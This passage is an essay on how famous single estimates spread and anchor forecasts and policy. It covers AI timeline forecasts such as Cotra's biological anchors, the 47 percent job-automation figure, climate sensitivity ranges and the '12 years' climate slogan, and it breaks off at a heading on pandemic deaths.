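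Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the report's error to this step. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become roughly 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Over ten years, her rate cuts the requirement by a factor of 14, while the actual rate cuts it by a factor of about 59,000. The anchor, a halving every 16 months, is an improvement of 68 percent a year, so Cotra would have been more accurate if she had kept it.

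Cotra warned readers not to rely on her numbers. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) she called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the key graphics on social media. Her median estimate spread anyway, and writers have variously given it as 2050, 2053 and 2055.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, combined the report with other evidence in 2021. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These were his main numerical inputs:

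| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Estimate from the history of AI research alone | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own summary | More than 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |

The third row comes from another Open Philanthropy report, which based its forecast only on how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested. Karnofsky took the report mainly as a reason not to be surprised if transformative AI came soon.

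He was open about how much of this came from his own organisation. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but thought it would be dangerous to wait for a mature field of experts. In a later essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended Cotra's method as a way to set limits on the date, whereas people who quoted "2050" were using it to pinpoint one.

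### Who deferred to whom

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has been unusually open about what moved his forecasts. According to AI Futures Project, he described his 2021 view as "roughly similar to Holden's" and repeated Holden Karnofsky's three probabilities. He also assumed, as a rule of thumb, that people who work on AI safety tend to expect AI too soon. Someone who cited Cotra, Karnofsky and Lifland in 2021 as three separate forecasts of 2050 to 2060 would have counted much of the same evidence three times.

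Lifland's later explanations cite both evidence and the influence of other people. In July 2022 he moved his median to 2050 because AI had improved faster than he expected on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. In mid-2024 he moved it to 2035, a change he attributes at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Lifland also influenced Kokotajlo, who gave an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic as his main reason for moving his own median to 2028. Kokotajlo added that events such as a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs had probably made him receptive to the argument.

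In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, asked 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, whom they deferred to on AI timelines. Respondents could rank three choices. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own independent view, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano formed a second group. Giving more points to first choices changed the order only slightly.

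This is good evidence that one person had an outsized influence on these respondents, but anyone could take the survey, so the respondents may not represent even the forums' users. The survey also didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each choice. They may have chosen "Myself" too often, since people on these forums admire having your own view. Some who named Karnofsky were indirectly deferring to Cotra.

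Cotra had also already moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022, so a respondent who was following her would have dropped 2050. One forum member did describe something closer to anchoring in a comment on the results. This person said that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers had strongly influenced their view even when they thought it was their own, and more than they would have allowed if they were seeing the forecasts for the first time.

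### When ten forecasts are worth two

Suppose ten forecasters each put 70 percent weight on one famous report and 30 percent on their own judgment. The report and the ten judgments are all unbiased, their errors are independent, and each has the same variance, σ². If the forecasters put a weight w on the report and there are n of them, the variance of their average is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

With w = 0.7 and n = 10, this is 0.49σ² + 0.009σ² = 0.499σ². The average of two fully independent forecasts would have a variance of 0.5σ², so the ten forecasts together are worth about two. Adding more people hardly helps:

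| Weight on the report | Ten forecasters are worth | A thousand forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 7.2 | 11 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Deferring can be reasonable for each of the ten forecasters, since it gives their forecast a variance of 0.58σ², compared with σ² if they used their own judgment alone. But when they all defer, the group loses most of what its members separately know.

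It also makes the group look more certain than it should. If σ is ten years, the ten forecasts typically differ from one another by only about three years. A reader who assumed they were independent would calculate a standard error of about one year for their average, when the actual standard error is about seven years.

The 70 percent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the true weight. If the report were far more accurate than the forecasters' own judgments, a high weight would make sense.

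People also have a reason to lean on a public number that has nothing to do with its accuracy, which is that others have seen it too. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin worked out the effect in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, everyone sees one public signal with precision a and a private signal with precision b, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. People want to be right, but they also want to match everyone else, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about matching. In equilibrium,

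weight on the public signal = a/(a + b(1 − r))

Someone who cares only about being right has r = 0. If the two signals are equally precise, she gives each a weight of one-half. With r = 0.5, the weight on the public signal rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. Both signals help her estimate the truth, but the public signal is much more useful for predicting what other people will say. Everyone else reasons the same way, which makes the public signal an even better predictor.

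When the public and private signals are equally precise, increasing the weight on the public signal from one-half to two-thirds raises the variance of each person's error by only 11 percent. But in the average of a large crowd, the private errors cancel out and the public error remains. The variance of that average rises by 78 percent, from 0.25 to 0.44 times the public signal's variance. The experts' wish to agree would therefore hurt a committee that polls many of them much more than it would hurt any single expert.

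It is unclear whether AI forecasters have a motive to stay close to the public figure. An unusual date can damage a researcher's credibility, much as Campbell and Sharpe suggested for economic forecasters who stray from the consensus. But a striking date also attracts attention, and forecasters who want to stand out would move away from the public figure.

### Shared evidence as the rival explanation

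Forecasters also move together when they see the same news. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved its author's timelines later, partly by extrapolating how quickly AI was learning to complete longer tasks. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 the same month. He had seen the same evidence, but had also just discussed timelines with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, and said he broadly agreed with him. We can't tell from their dates alone how much of the change came from GPT-5 and how much from the conversation.

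Sarma and colleagues at RAND note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement between "independent" methods as strengthening the signal. It does help, because a mistake in Cotra's model wouldn't directly change a survey of thousands of researchers. But the people who use these methods read one another, so agreement among the three is probably stronger evidence than one method alone but weaker than three fully independent methods would provide. Karnofsky, for example, combined a survey with Cotra's model, and traders in prediction markets can look up both.

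The large revisions since 2020 are evidence against a fixed anchor. Within two years, Cotra moved her own median about ten years earlier, and Lifland moved his by almost three decades before reversing direction. Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030, so he used her framework without staying near her date. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk, objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition must come first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

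Experts also still disagree widely. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. A single median can't have led all experts to the same date, though there could still be strong deference within each camp.

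These objections also don't rule out a weaker kind of anchoring, in which people make large revisions but still revise too little. Their forecasts should then keep moving in the same direction as they catch up. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. That hints at slow updating, but it is a short series from one person, and several years of surprisingly fast progress could produce the same run. His next two revisions moved the median later.

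### Did the famous estimates steer funding?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky alleges that two estimates effectively determined Open Philanthropy's grants before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One was Cotra's 2020 median timeline of about 30 years, and the other was Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a roughly 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

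Yudkowsky thinks Carlsmith reached such a low number by multiplying the probabilities of too many separate steps. Small differences matter in that kind of calculation. Six steps at 60 percent each give an overall probability of about 5 percent, while six at 80 percent give 26 percent. Yudkowsky is criticizing how Carlsmith produced the figure, which isn't evidence that the figure anchored anyone.

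Yudkowsky invited people with inside knowledge to correct him. One researcher, whose centre had received Open Philanthropy money, agreed that a 30-year median and a risk of about 10 percent fairly summarised the organisation's views around 2020. But he doubted that these views had much effect on its grants for technical research, because people preferred to work on scenarios in which AI came sooner and they could make more difference. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had written in 2016 that his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance in the next 20 years was important to making AI a priority. If that is right, the chance of AI arriving early influenced more of the funding than the median forecast did.

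These recollections come from people with a stake in the argument. The dispute is also only indirect evidence about government policy, because Open Philanthropy is a private funder. Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers knew which views would please the funder. If so, they would have had a motive to match those views even if nobody at Open Philanthropy asked them to, similar to the motive represented by r in Morris and Shin's formula.

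### Keeping forecasts independent

Open Philanthropy seems to have worried about this too. The same researcher once asked one of its staff for an opinion, and the staff member declined because they didn't want grantees to adapt their work to the funder's beliefs. He found this frustrating. He also thought that admirers of Open Philanthropy and admirers of Yudkowsky both underestimate how much they defer.

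Disclosure is a milder safeguard. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, asks people to say where their number comes from instead of only giving "median 2040". They might say, for example, that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they put their own numbers into her model after half an hour's thought. Someone collecting ten forecasts could then see that six came from the same source. But people don't always know when they are deferring. In the discussion of the post, Clarke agreed with a commenter that you can believe you are responding to someone's technical reasons when you are just trusting them, and said he had often done this himself.

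Collecting each person's forecast before they see anyone else's is more reliable. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students repeatedly estimate facts such as crime figures. When students could see one another's estimates, their answers grew more alike and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

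In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), Zhi Da and Xing Huang found a similar pattern among people forecasting company earnings on the website Estimize. Users who looked at more of other users' forecasts put less weight on their own information. Their individual forecasts improved, but the consensus got worse, as in the calculation above. The consensus was more accurate in experiments that hid other users' forecasts for randomly chosen stocks. Estimize then started hiding the crowd's forecast until users had entered their own.

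Organisers can average the private first-round forecasts to get the group's estimate. They can still keep the benefits of discussion by then showing everybody the results and letting individuals revise the numbers they will use themselves.

Hiding forecasters' answers from each other works less well for AI than for earnings, because AI forecasters may have read the same famous report years earlier. An organiser could ask them which reports they have read and whether they remember the headline dates, then compare forecasts from people who remember the dates and people who don't. The comparison would be rough, since people who read such reports also differ in other ways.

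If a report has influenced nearly everyone, checking it is more useful than polling more people. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with what happens. In the example with a 70 percent weight, the report's error accounts for 98 percent of the variance of the average forecast. Halving the variance of the report's error would make the ten forecasts as informative as almost four independent ones, while adding 990 more forecasters would still leave them only as informative as about two. Reviewers of Cotra's report could start with algorithmic progress, which she wrote was the main component of her model that she had spent the least time thinking about.

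## The claim that 47 percent of jobs are at risk

Cotra's report mainly influenced people who already followed AI closely. The estimate that 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk of automation is much better known, and it reached central banks, international organisations and supporters of basic income. It dates from September 2013, so economists have had time to compare it with what happened to employment.

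### How 70 judgments produced the figure

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, first worked with other machine learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

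They then described each occupation by nine ratings from O\*NET, a US government database. The ratings cover what they considered the main obstacles to automation, which were dexterity and work in cramped spaces, creativity, and social skills such as negotiation. A statistical model learned from the 70 labels how the ratings related to automatability. It gave every occupation a score, f, and converted the score into a probability:

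probability = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, and a score of 2 means about 88 percent. An occupation unlike any of the labelled ones gets a score near 0, so a probability near 50 percent may only reflect a lack of similar labelled occupations.

Frey and Osborne estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, which together covered about 97 percent of US jobs. They classed occupations above 70 percent as "high risk", and these accounted for 47 percent of US employment.

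The 47 percent figure is the share of jobs in occupations whose estimated probability of automation is above 70 percent. It is not the chance that a particular job will disappear or the expected share of automatable jobs. For example, if three occupations have a million workers each and probabilities of 95, 72 and 65 percent, two are above the cut-off, so 67 percent of the jobs are at high risk. The expected share of automatable jobs is the average probability, about 77 percent. With a cut-off of 75 percent, only 33 percent of the jobs would be at high risk.

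The choice of cut-off matters for the real data too. The economists Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated the share of US employees at high risk:

| Cut-off | Share at "high risk" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64.2% |
| 60% | 59.7% |
| 70% | 48.2% |
| 80% | 42.6% |
| 90% | 31.2% |
| 95% | 16.7% |

They left out the self-employed, which probably explains why they got 48.2 percent instead of 47 at the original cut-off.

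Coelli and Borland also question the labels. Frey and Osborne labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O\*NET lists interviewing workers and advising managers among the tasks in these jobs. Frey and Osborne tested their model by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model rated the first as more automatable about 89 percent of the time. This shows the labels were consistent, but if the experts consistently overestimated what machines could do, the model would have learned to do the same.

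### What Frey and Osborne said they had estimated

Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate, since that also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010 and ignored any that new technology might create.

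Elsewhere, "The Future of Employment" reads more like a forecast. It suggests reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline" and says that computers are likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon".

Five years later, in *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey complained that people had taken their estimate to imply an "employment apocalypse". They wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." Yet their own school at Oxford, the Oxford Martin School, called it "a startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019), and in 2020 Frey told New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

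### Caveats lost in later uses

Researchers in other countries applied the American probabilities to their own employment statistics. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) lists results of about 35 percent for Finland, 59 percent for Germany and 45 to more than 60 percent across Europe. According to Coelli and Borland, the World Bank applied the probabilities to 40 developing countries. These estimates rely on the assumption that each occupation involves the same work as in the United States. They also depend on the original 70 labels, so their high percentages are not independent confirmation of the 47 percent figure or evidence of anchoring.

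*New Statesman* reports that the Bank of England and President Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers also adopted the method, and that it showed 35 percent of British jobs "would be impacted". This wording presents a technical possibility as a definite effect, but it is the magazine's, and the Bank may have been more careful.

Arntz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They introduce the study as suggesting that computers could do 47 percent of Americans' jobs "within the next 10 to 20 years". This leaves out the words "unspecified" and "perhaps", though they quote the fuller wording later in the paper.

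An article on the website of the Citizen's Income Trust, which promotes debate about basic income in Britain, kept the time frame "perhaps the next decade or two" but said that Frey and Osborne had "predicted" the risk.

The boldest of these versions comes from a critic, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US advocacy body that favours automation. ITIF's *Oops* (2022) describes the study as estimating that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of US jobs over 20 years. This wording treats jobs that machines might be able to do as jobs that will disappear, which makes the estimate much easier to refute.

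The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) kept the main caveat and called the study more of a thought exercise than a forecast. But it dated the study to 2017, when a journal published it. A reader who counted "a decade or two" from 2017 would get 2027 to 2037 instead of 2023 to 2033. Citing the 2023 AI Impacts survey by its journal date creates the same problem.

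### Why other economists got 9 and 14 percent

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues thought this exaggerated the risk, because people with the same job title do different things and many of them do some work that is hard to automate. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 percent probability, but only 24 percent of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92 percent probability, but only 4 percent of them could do their jobs without either.

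Arntz and colleagues therefore used an international survey in which workers described their own tasks. They matched American respondents to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities by broad occupation, estimated how tasks and other characteristics related to those probabilities, and calculated a new probability for each worker. They kept the 70 percent cut-off, and only 9 percent of American jobs exceeded it. The average for 21 OECD countries was also 9 percent.

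Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, used finer occupational categories and chose survey questions closer to the obstacles to automation identified in the original study. They put 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries above the 70 percent cut-off for probability of automation, and another 32 percent between 50 and 70 percent. The 14 percent is an international average, while the 47 percent it is often compared with is for the United States. *New Statesman* gives the OECD's 2018 figure for the United States as 10 percent.

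The gap may come from the survey that Arntz and colleagues used rather than from differences between workers. The survey divides workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, and Coelli and Borland think this mostly blurs the differences between occupations. Suppose one group contains two equally large occupations with automation probabilities of 95 and 15 percent. Frey and Osborne would put half of the workers at high risk. If the survey doesn't separate the two occupations, everyone gets the average of 55 percent and nobody counts as high risk, even if all the workers in each occupation do identical work.

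Osborne and Frey also objected that Arntz and colleagues included sex, education and income in their model, so a female taxi driver with a PhD would appear safer from self-driving cars than a male driver without one. Osborne and Frey doubted that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain a fall from 47 to 14 percent, and pointed out that employers can standardise work to suit a machine. Farm labourers once did somewhat different jobs depending on the soil and weather, but nearly all of them in rich countries eventually used tractors.

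Both lower estimates start from the same 70 expert judgments, so neither is an independent check on the labels. A later OECD paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, used a new survey of AI experts, who rated about 100 skills and abilities instead of whole occupations.

### Whether the lower figures replaced 47 percent

The lower figures got less attention at first. LSE's *Are the robots about to take all the jobs* called the 9 percent study "predictably underreported". According to *AI poses less risk to jobs than feared*, from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, the 14 percent study attracted little attention until the *Financial Times* covered it a month after publication. RNZ adds that the BBC had already used the 47 percent study in a popular tool for looking up the risk to one's own job.

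Coelli and Borland counted over 4,100 citations of the 47 percent study in August 2019. An August 2025 copy of Wikipedia's *Carl Benedikt Frey* article, on Autismit wiki, gives over 17,000. People kept citing the study despite the lower estimates. But the totals include citations by critics, and they don't show how many writers gave the 47 percent figure without a lower estimate. *New Statesman* contrasted it with the OECD's lower figures in 2020 and again in a later article.

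Writers dropped caveats from the lower figures as well. That later article says that less than 10 percent of US jobs were "likely to be automated", although the OECD researchers had estimated only what machines could do. The OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) says that "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation". Two years earlier, in an OECD working paper, Arntz and colleagues had warned against equating such shares with job losses.

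### Comparisons with employment since 2013

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018. They accepted that Frey and Osborne hadn't tried to predict total employment, so they asked only whether occupations with higher probabilities had grown more slowly than others.

Employment grew a little more slowly in occupations rated more likely to be automated. On average, it grew by about 13 percent in occupations with a probability near zero and by about 6.4 percent in those near 100 percent. This relationship was statistically significant but explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations. Employment in high-risk occupations still grew by about 7.4 percent overall. The number of personal care aides, one of these occupations, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

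Economists already had a simpler way to predict which jobs computers would affect, based on how routine the work is. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for broad types of routine and non-routine work, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities shrank from 6.6 to 2.7 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily explain. Frey and Osborne's probabilities therefore added little or nothing to the older method. Extending the period back to 2010 didn't change the main findings.

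ITIF compared the probabilities with employment from 2013 to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and job losses. This relationship was also weak but in the expected direction, and it accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. ITIF cited insurance underwriters, whose numbers grew by 16.4 percent despite a very high risk score, and recreational therapists, whose numbers fell by 8.9 percent despite a very low one. It also noted that the US economy had added 16 million jobs. That growth counts against the forecast of mass job losses that ITIF attributed to Frey and Osborne, but not against their claim about what machines could technically do.

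It would be hard to refute that claim with employment data. The second of the two decades runs until 2033, and "perhaps" allows for longer, so there is no date on which the estimate becomes wrong. Frey and Osborne also wrote that nobody can judge whether an occupation is truly automatable until someone has automated it.

### The authors' reappraisal

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), written after the release of ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne described their old result as an estimate that 47 percent of jobs "are exposed" to advances in machine learning and robotics. They concluded that AI could now do many social tasks online and creative tasks that recombine existing ideas, which they had considered fairly safe in 2013. They still expected work that depends on long-standing personal relationships, original ideas or physical activity in unpredictable settings to be hard to automate.

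They gave no new percentage. Applying the old method to current technology would require new labels, and perhaps different ratings, since the 2013 model treated social skill as an obstacle to automation wherever people used it. The 47 percent figure is based on jobs from 2010 and experts' views of technology in 2013, so it is outdated as a measure of today's exposure. Presenting it as current is a milder form of persistence than repeating a withdrawn number.

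### Basic income and the evidence for a policy effect

The most specific policy link is to Finland, which paid a basic income to selected unemployed people in 2017 and 2018. *New Statesman* reports that Olli Kangas, one of the experiment's chief architects, cited Frey and Osborne. But *Basic Income Experiment in Finland* (Kangas and Kalliomaa-Puha, 2016) lists several motives for the trial, including stronger incentives to work, simpler benefits, less bureaucracy and a social policy better suited to a changing labour market. Automation could come under the last, but the others would have been reasons for a trial even without automation.

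The choice of participants also fits the other motives better. Kangas writes in *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment* that all of them were already receiving basic unemployment benefits from the state. Studying such a group can help show whether benefit rules discourage unemployed people from taking work, but it reveals little about how a whole society would cope if machines did half of its jobs.

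Frey himself opposes a universal basic income. He told *New Statesman* that replacing existing welfare systems with one would worsen inequality, and that he preferred a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes. Officials could therefore reasonably have accepted his figure and rejected the policy that campaigners linked to it.

There is better evidence that the study led to more research. The Oxford Martin School says the study led to a programme on the future of work, which the bank Citi supported. The OECD's employment directorate commissioned the paper by Arntz and colleagues, who wrote that studies using Frey and Osborne's approach had fuelled the debate. Their estimate for the United States was less than a fifth of Frey and Osborne's.

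## Single figures in climate and pandemic policy

Nobody was officially responsible for updating the 47 percent figure. By contrast, official bodies in climate science and epidemiology do revise important estimates, and inquiries and scholars have examined how governments used them. Four figures from these fields provide evidence about detachment and policy effect, but not about anchoring in the psychological sense, although scholars have called one of them an anchor.

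### How five model runs became 1.5 to 4.5 °C

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In July 1979, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to assess the evidence for the White House's science office.

In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues relied mainly on five computer predictions from two laboratories, and only one of the five had been published. The first laboratory's models gave average warmings of about 3, 3 and 2 °C, and the second's gave 3.5 and 3.9 °C. The group thought the first set probably understated some of the feedbacks that amplify warming and the second set overstated them. It therefore took 2 °C as a lower bound and 3.5 °C, from the more realistic of the second laboratory's models, as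 an upper bound.

The group then widened the range by half a degree at the bottom and a full degree at the top, where it was less sure about the effect of high clouds. The new range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C.

In their fourth chapter, Charney and colleagues called their reading of the models "at best informed guesses". Their summary omits this remark and gives the warming as near 3 °C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C", so the figure had lost a caveat before anyone outside the group repeated it.

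In statistics, a probable error gives a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. If the group meant the term literally and assumed a bell curve, there was a 25 percent chance that sensitivity was above 4.5 °C. But the same curve would give a 9 percent chance that extra carbon dioxide cools the planet, and the group had found nothing that could reverse the warming, so it probably used the term loosely.

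### Evidence or convention?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in its first three reports. In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues asked how the numbers could stay the same while the science behind them changed so much. They concluded that scientists had kept the numbers but adjusted what the numbers meant.

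According to Lahn's *Boundary Objects*, climate modellers first used sensitivity to compare models, assessment reports then used it as shorthand for how much warming to expect, and policymakers came to treat it as a measurable property of the Earth. The shared range let these groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it meant. Van der Sluijs and colleagues used "anchoring device" to mean something that holds a debate steady, which is closer to a focal point than to a bias in numerical judgment.

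The probability attached to the range changed too. According to Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Charney's group did not try to quantify the chance that the true value was inside the range it gave in 1979. The IPCC's 2013 report gave the same numbers as a "likely" range, meaning at least a 66 percent chance. Yet in their plain-language summary, Sherwood and colleagues write that Charney's group concluded sensitivity "probably" lies in the range.

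| Assessment | Range | Best estimate | Probability given for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Near 3 °C | None |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 °C | About 3 °C | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 °C | 3 °C | At least 66% |

Convention didn't completely fix the range. As the table shows, the IPCC raised the lower bound in 2007 and reversed the change in 2013. Scientific American's *IPCC Revises Climate Sensitivity* reports that climate sceptics cited a leaked draft of the 2013 report as proof that earlier estimates had been exaggerated. Assessors who expect that reaction have a reason to leave a well-known number unchanged unless the evidence against it is strong.

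The IPCC also dropped its best estimate in 2013. One objection to the change, raised in a discussion that Pearce (2013) hosted, was that a bare range doesn't show which values in it are more likely. A minister who sees only "1.5 to 4.5" may assume that 1.5 is as likely as 3.

The range also stayed wide for scientific reasons. Hausfather (2018) notes in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* that it did so despite many studies that claimed to narrow it. Rounding probably helped too. If assessors round bounds to the nearest half degree, any lower bound between 1.25 and 1.75 °C becomes 1.5 °C.

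Sherwood and colleagues finally narrowed the range by combining three lines of evidence: how feedbacks such as clouds work, how much the Earth has warmed since the 19th century, and how its climate changed in the distant past. Their main calculation gives a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. When they varied their assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. The three lines agreed and seemed largely independent, so together they ruled out more values than any could alone. Judgment still played a part, and Undorf (2022) points out that Sherwood and colleagues call some of their choices of method "unavoidably subjective".

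In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues called it virtually certain that sensitivity is above 1.5 °C. Charney's lower bound therefore looks almost impossible now, though his central estimate has held up well. The evidence seems to have supported the middle of the range all along. The exact ends owed more to convention, because nine people working from five model runs were very unlikely to find bounds that decades of research would independently reproduce. A range can thus become as fixed as a single number, although nobody can say how the estimates would have developed if the 1979 group had published 1 to 5 °C.

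### What the range did to climate policy

According to Lahn, Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair and a member of Charney's group in 1979, made the range one of his key messages to governments at the first UN climate conference in 1995. Debate about how much climate change was dangerous came to centre on a limit to the rise in global temperature, partly because climate sensitivity already summarised the problem in degrees. The European Union adopted a 2 °C limit in 1996, and the UN climate talks followed in 2010.

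This is reasonable evidence that the concept of climate sensitivity influenced the form of climate policy. It is much weaker evidence that the particular numbers did, because governments could have chosen a 2 °C limit even if the range had been 1 to 5 °C.

The numbers matter more when a government turns a temperature limit into a limit on carbon dioxide. Warming rises by the same amount each time the concentration doubles, so

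eventual warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)

Before industrialisation, the carbon dioxide concentration was about 280 parts per million. At 450 parts per million, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio to that level is about 0.68, so a sensitivity of 3 °C gives about 2.1 °C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone. The old sensitivity range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C gives 1.0 to 3.1 °C of warming, and the 2021 range of 2.5 to 4 °C gives 1.7 to 2.7 °C. A government that used only the central value might think that 450 parts per million would roughly meet a 2 °C target, even though warming could well go far past it.

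In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, which then become "anchored via numerical estimates in the minds of policy-makers", and that governments also need to hear about more extreme possibilities. This is an argument by experienced climate researchers, who did not measure what policymakers believed.

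### "12 years to save the planet"

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on global warming of 1.5 °C. In scenarios that kept warming to about that level with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. The middle half of these scenarios had cuts of 40 to 60 percent by 2030.

*The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". The following January, US representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if we didn't address climate change. She later said she hadn't meant it literally.

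Twelve years was the time between the IPCC's report and 2030, a milestone on the way to net zero. The IPCC expected warming to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. It didn't identify 2030 as the point at which catastrophe would begin or become unavoidable.

Another way to get a deadline is to divide the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit by the amount it emits each year, which the IPCC put at about 42 billion tonnes. The answer depends on how sure you want to be of staying below 1.5 °C, and on how you measure the warming so far:

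| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | Measure of past warming | Remaining budget from 2018 (billion tonnes) | Years at constant emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | Air temperature everywhere | 420 | 10 |
| 50% | Air temperature everywhere | 580 | 14 |
| 66% | Air over land, water at the sea surface | 570 | 14 |
| 50% | Air over land, water at the sea surface | 770 | 18 |

Even these figures look too exact, because the IPCC thought uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could shift the budget by 400 billion tonnes, or nearly ten years of emissions, either way.

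Myles Allen, who co-wrote the special report, asked climate protesters in April 2019 to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. He explained in *The Conversation* that every half degree matters and that the IPCC had not drawn a boundary at 1.5 °C. A few months later, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned in *Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous* (2019) that deadlines could lead to cynicism once they passed, or make drastic emergency measures seem justified. Both articles argued that harm was possible, but neither measured how the slogan affected public opinion.

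The special report itself has a better-documented effect on policy. A week after it came out, the British, Scottish and Welsh governments asked their official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, to review the UK's long-term emissions target in light of it. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made this law in June 2019. The date matches the report's less famous milestone. Climate protests that used the 12-year slogan may have helped the law pass, but many other things may have too, and most of the protests came after the governments' request to the committee.

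In the United States, the Green New Deal resolution, which Ocasio-Cortez and others sponsored in February 2019, cited the special report's range of 40 to 60 percent for cuts by 2030. The slogan had left out that range. Congress never passed the resolution.

### The 510,000 deaths that nobody expected

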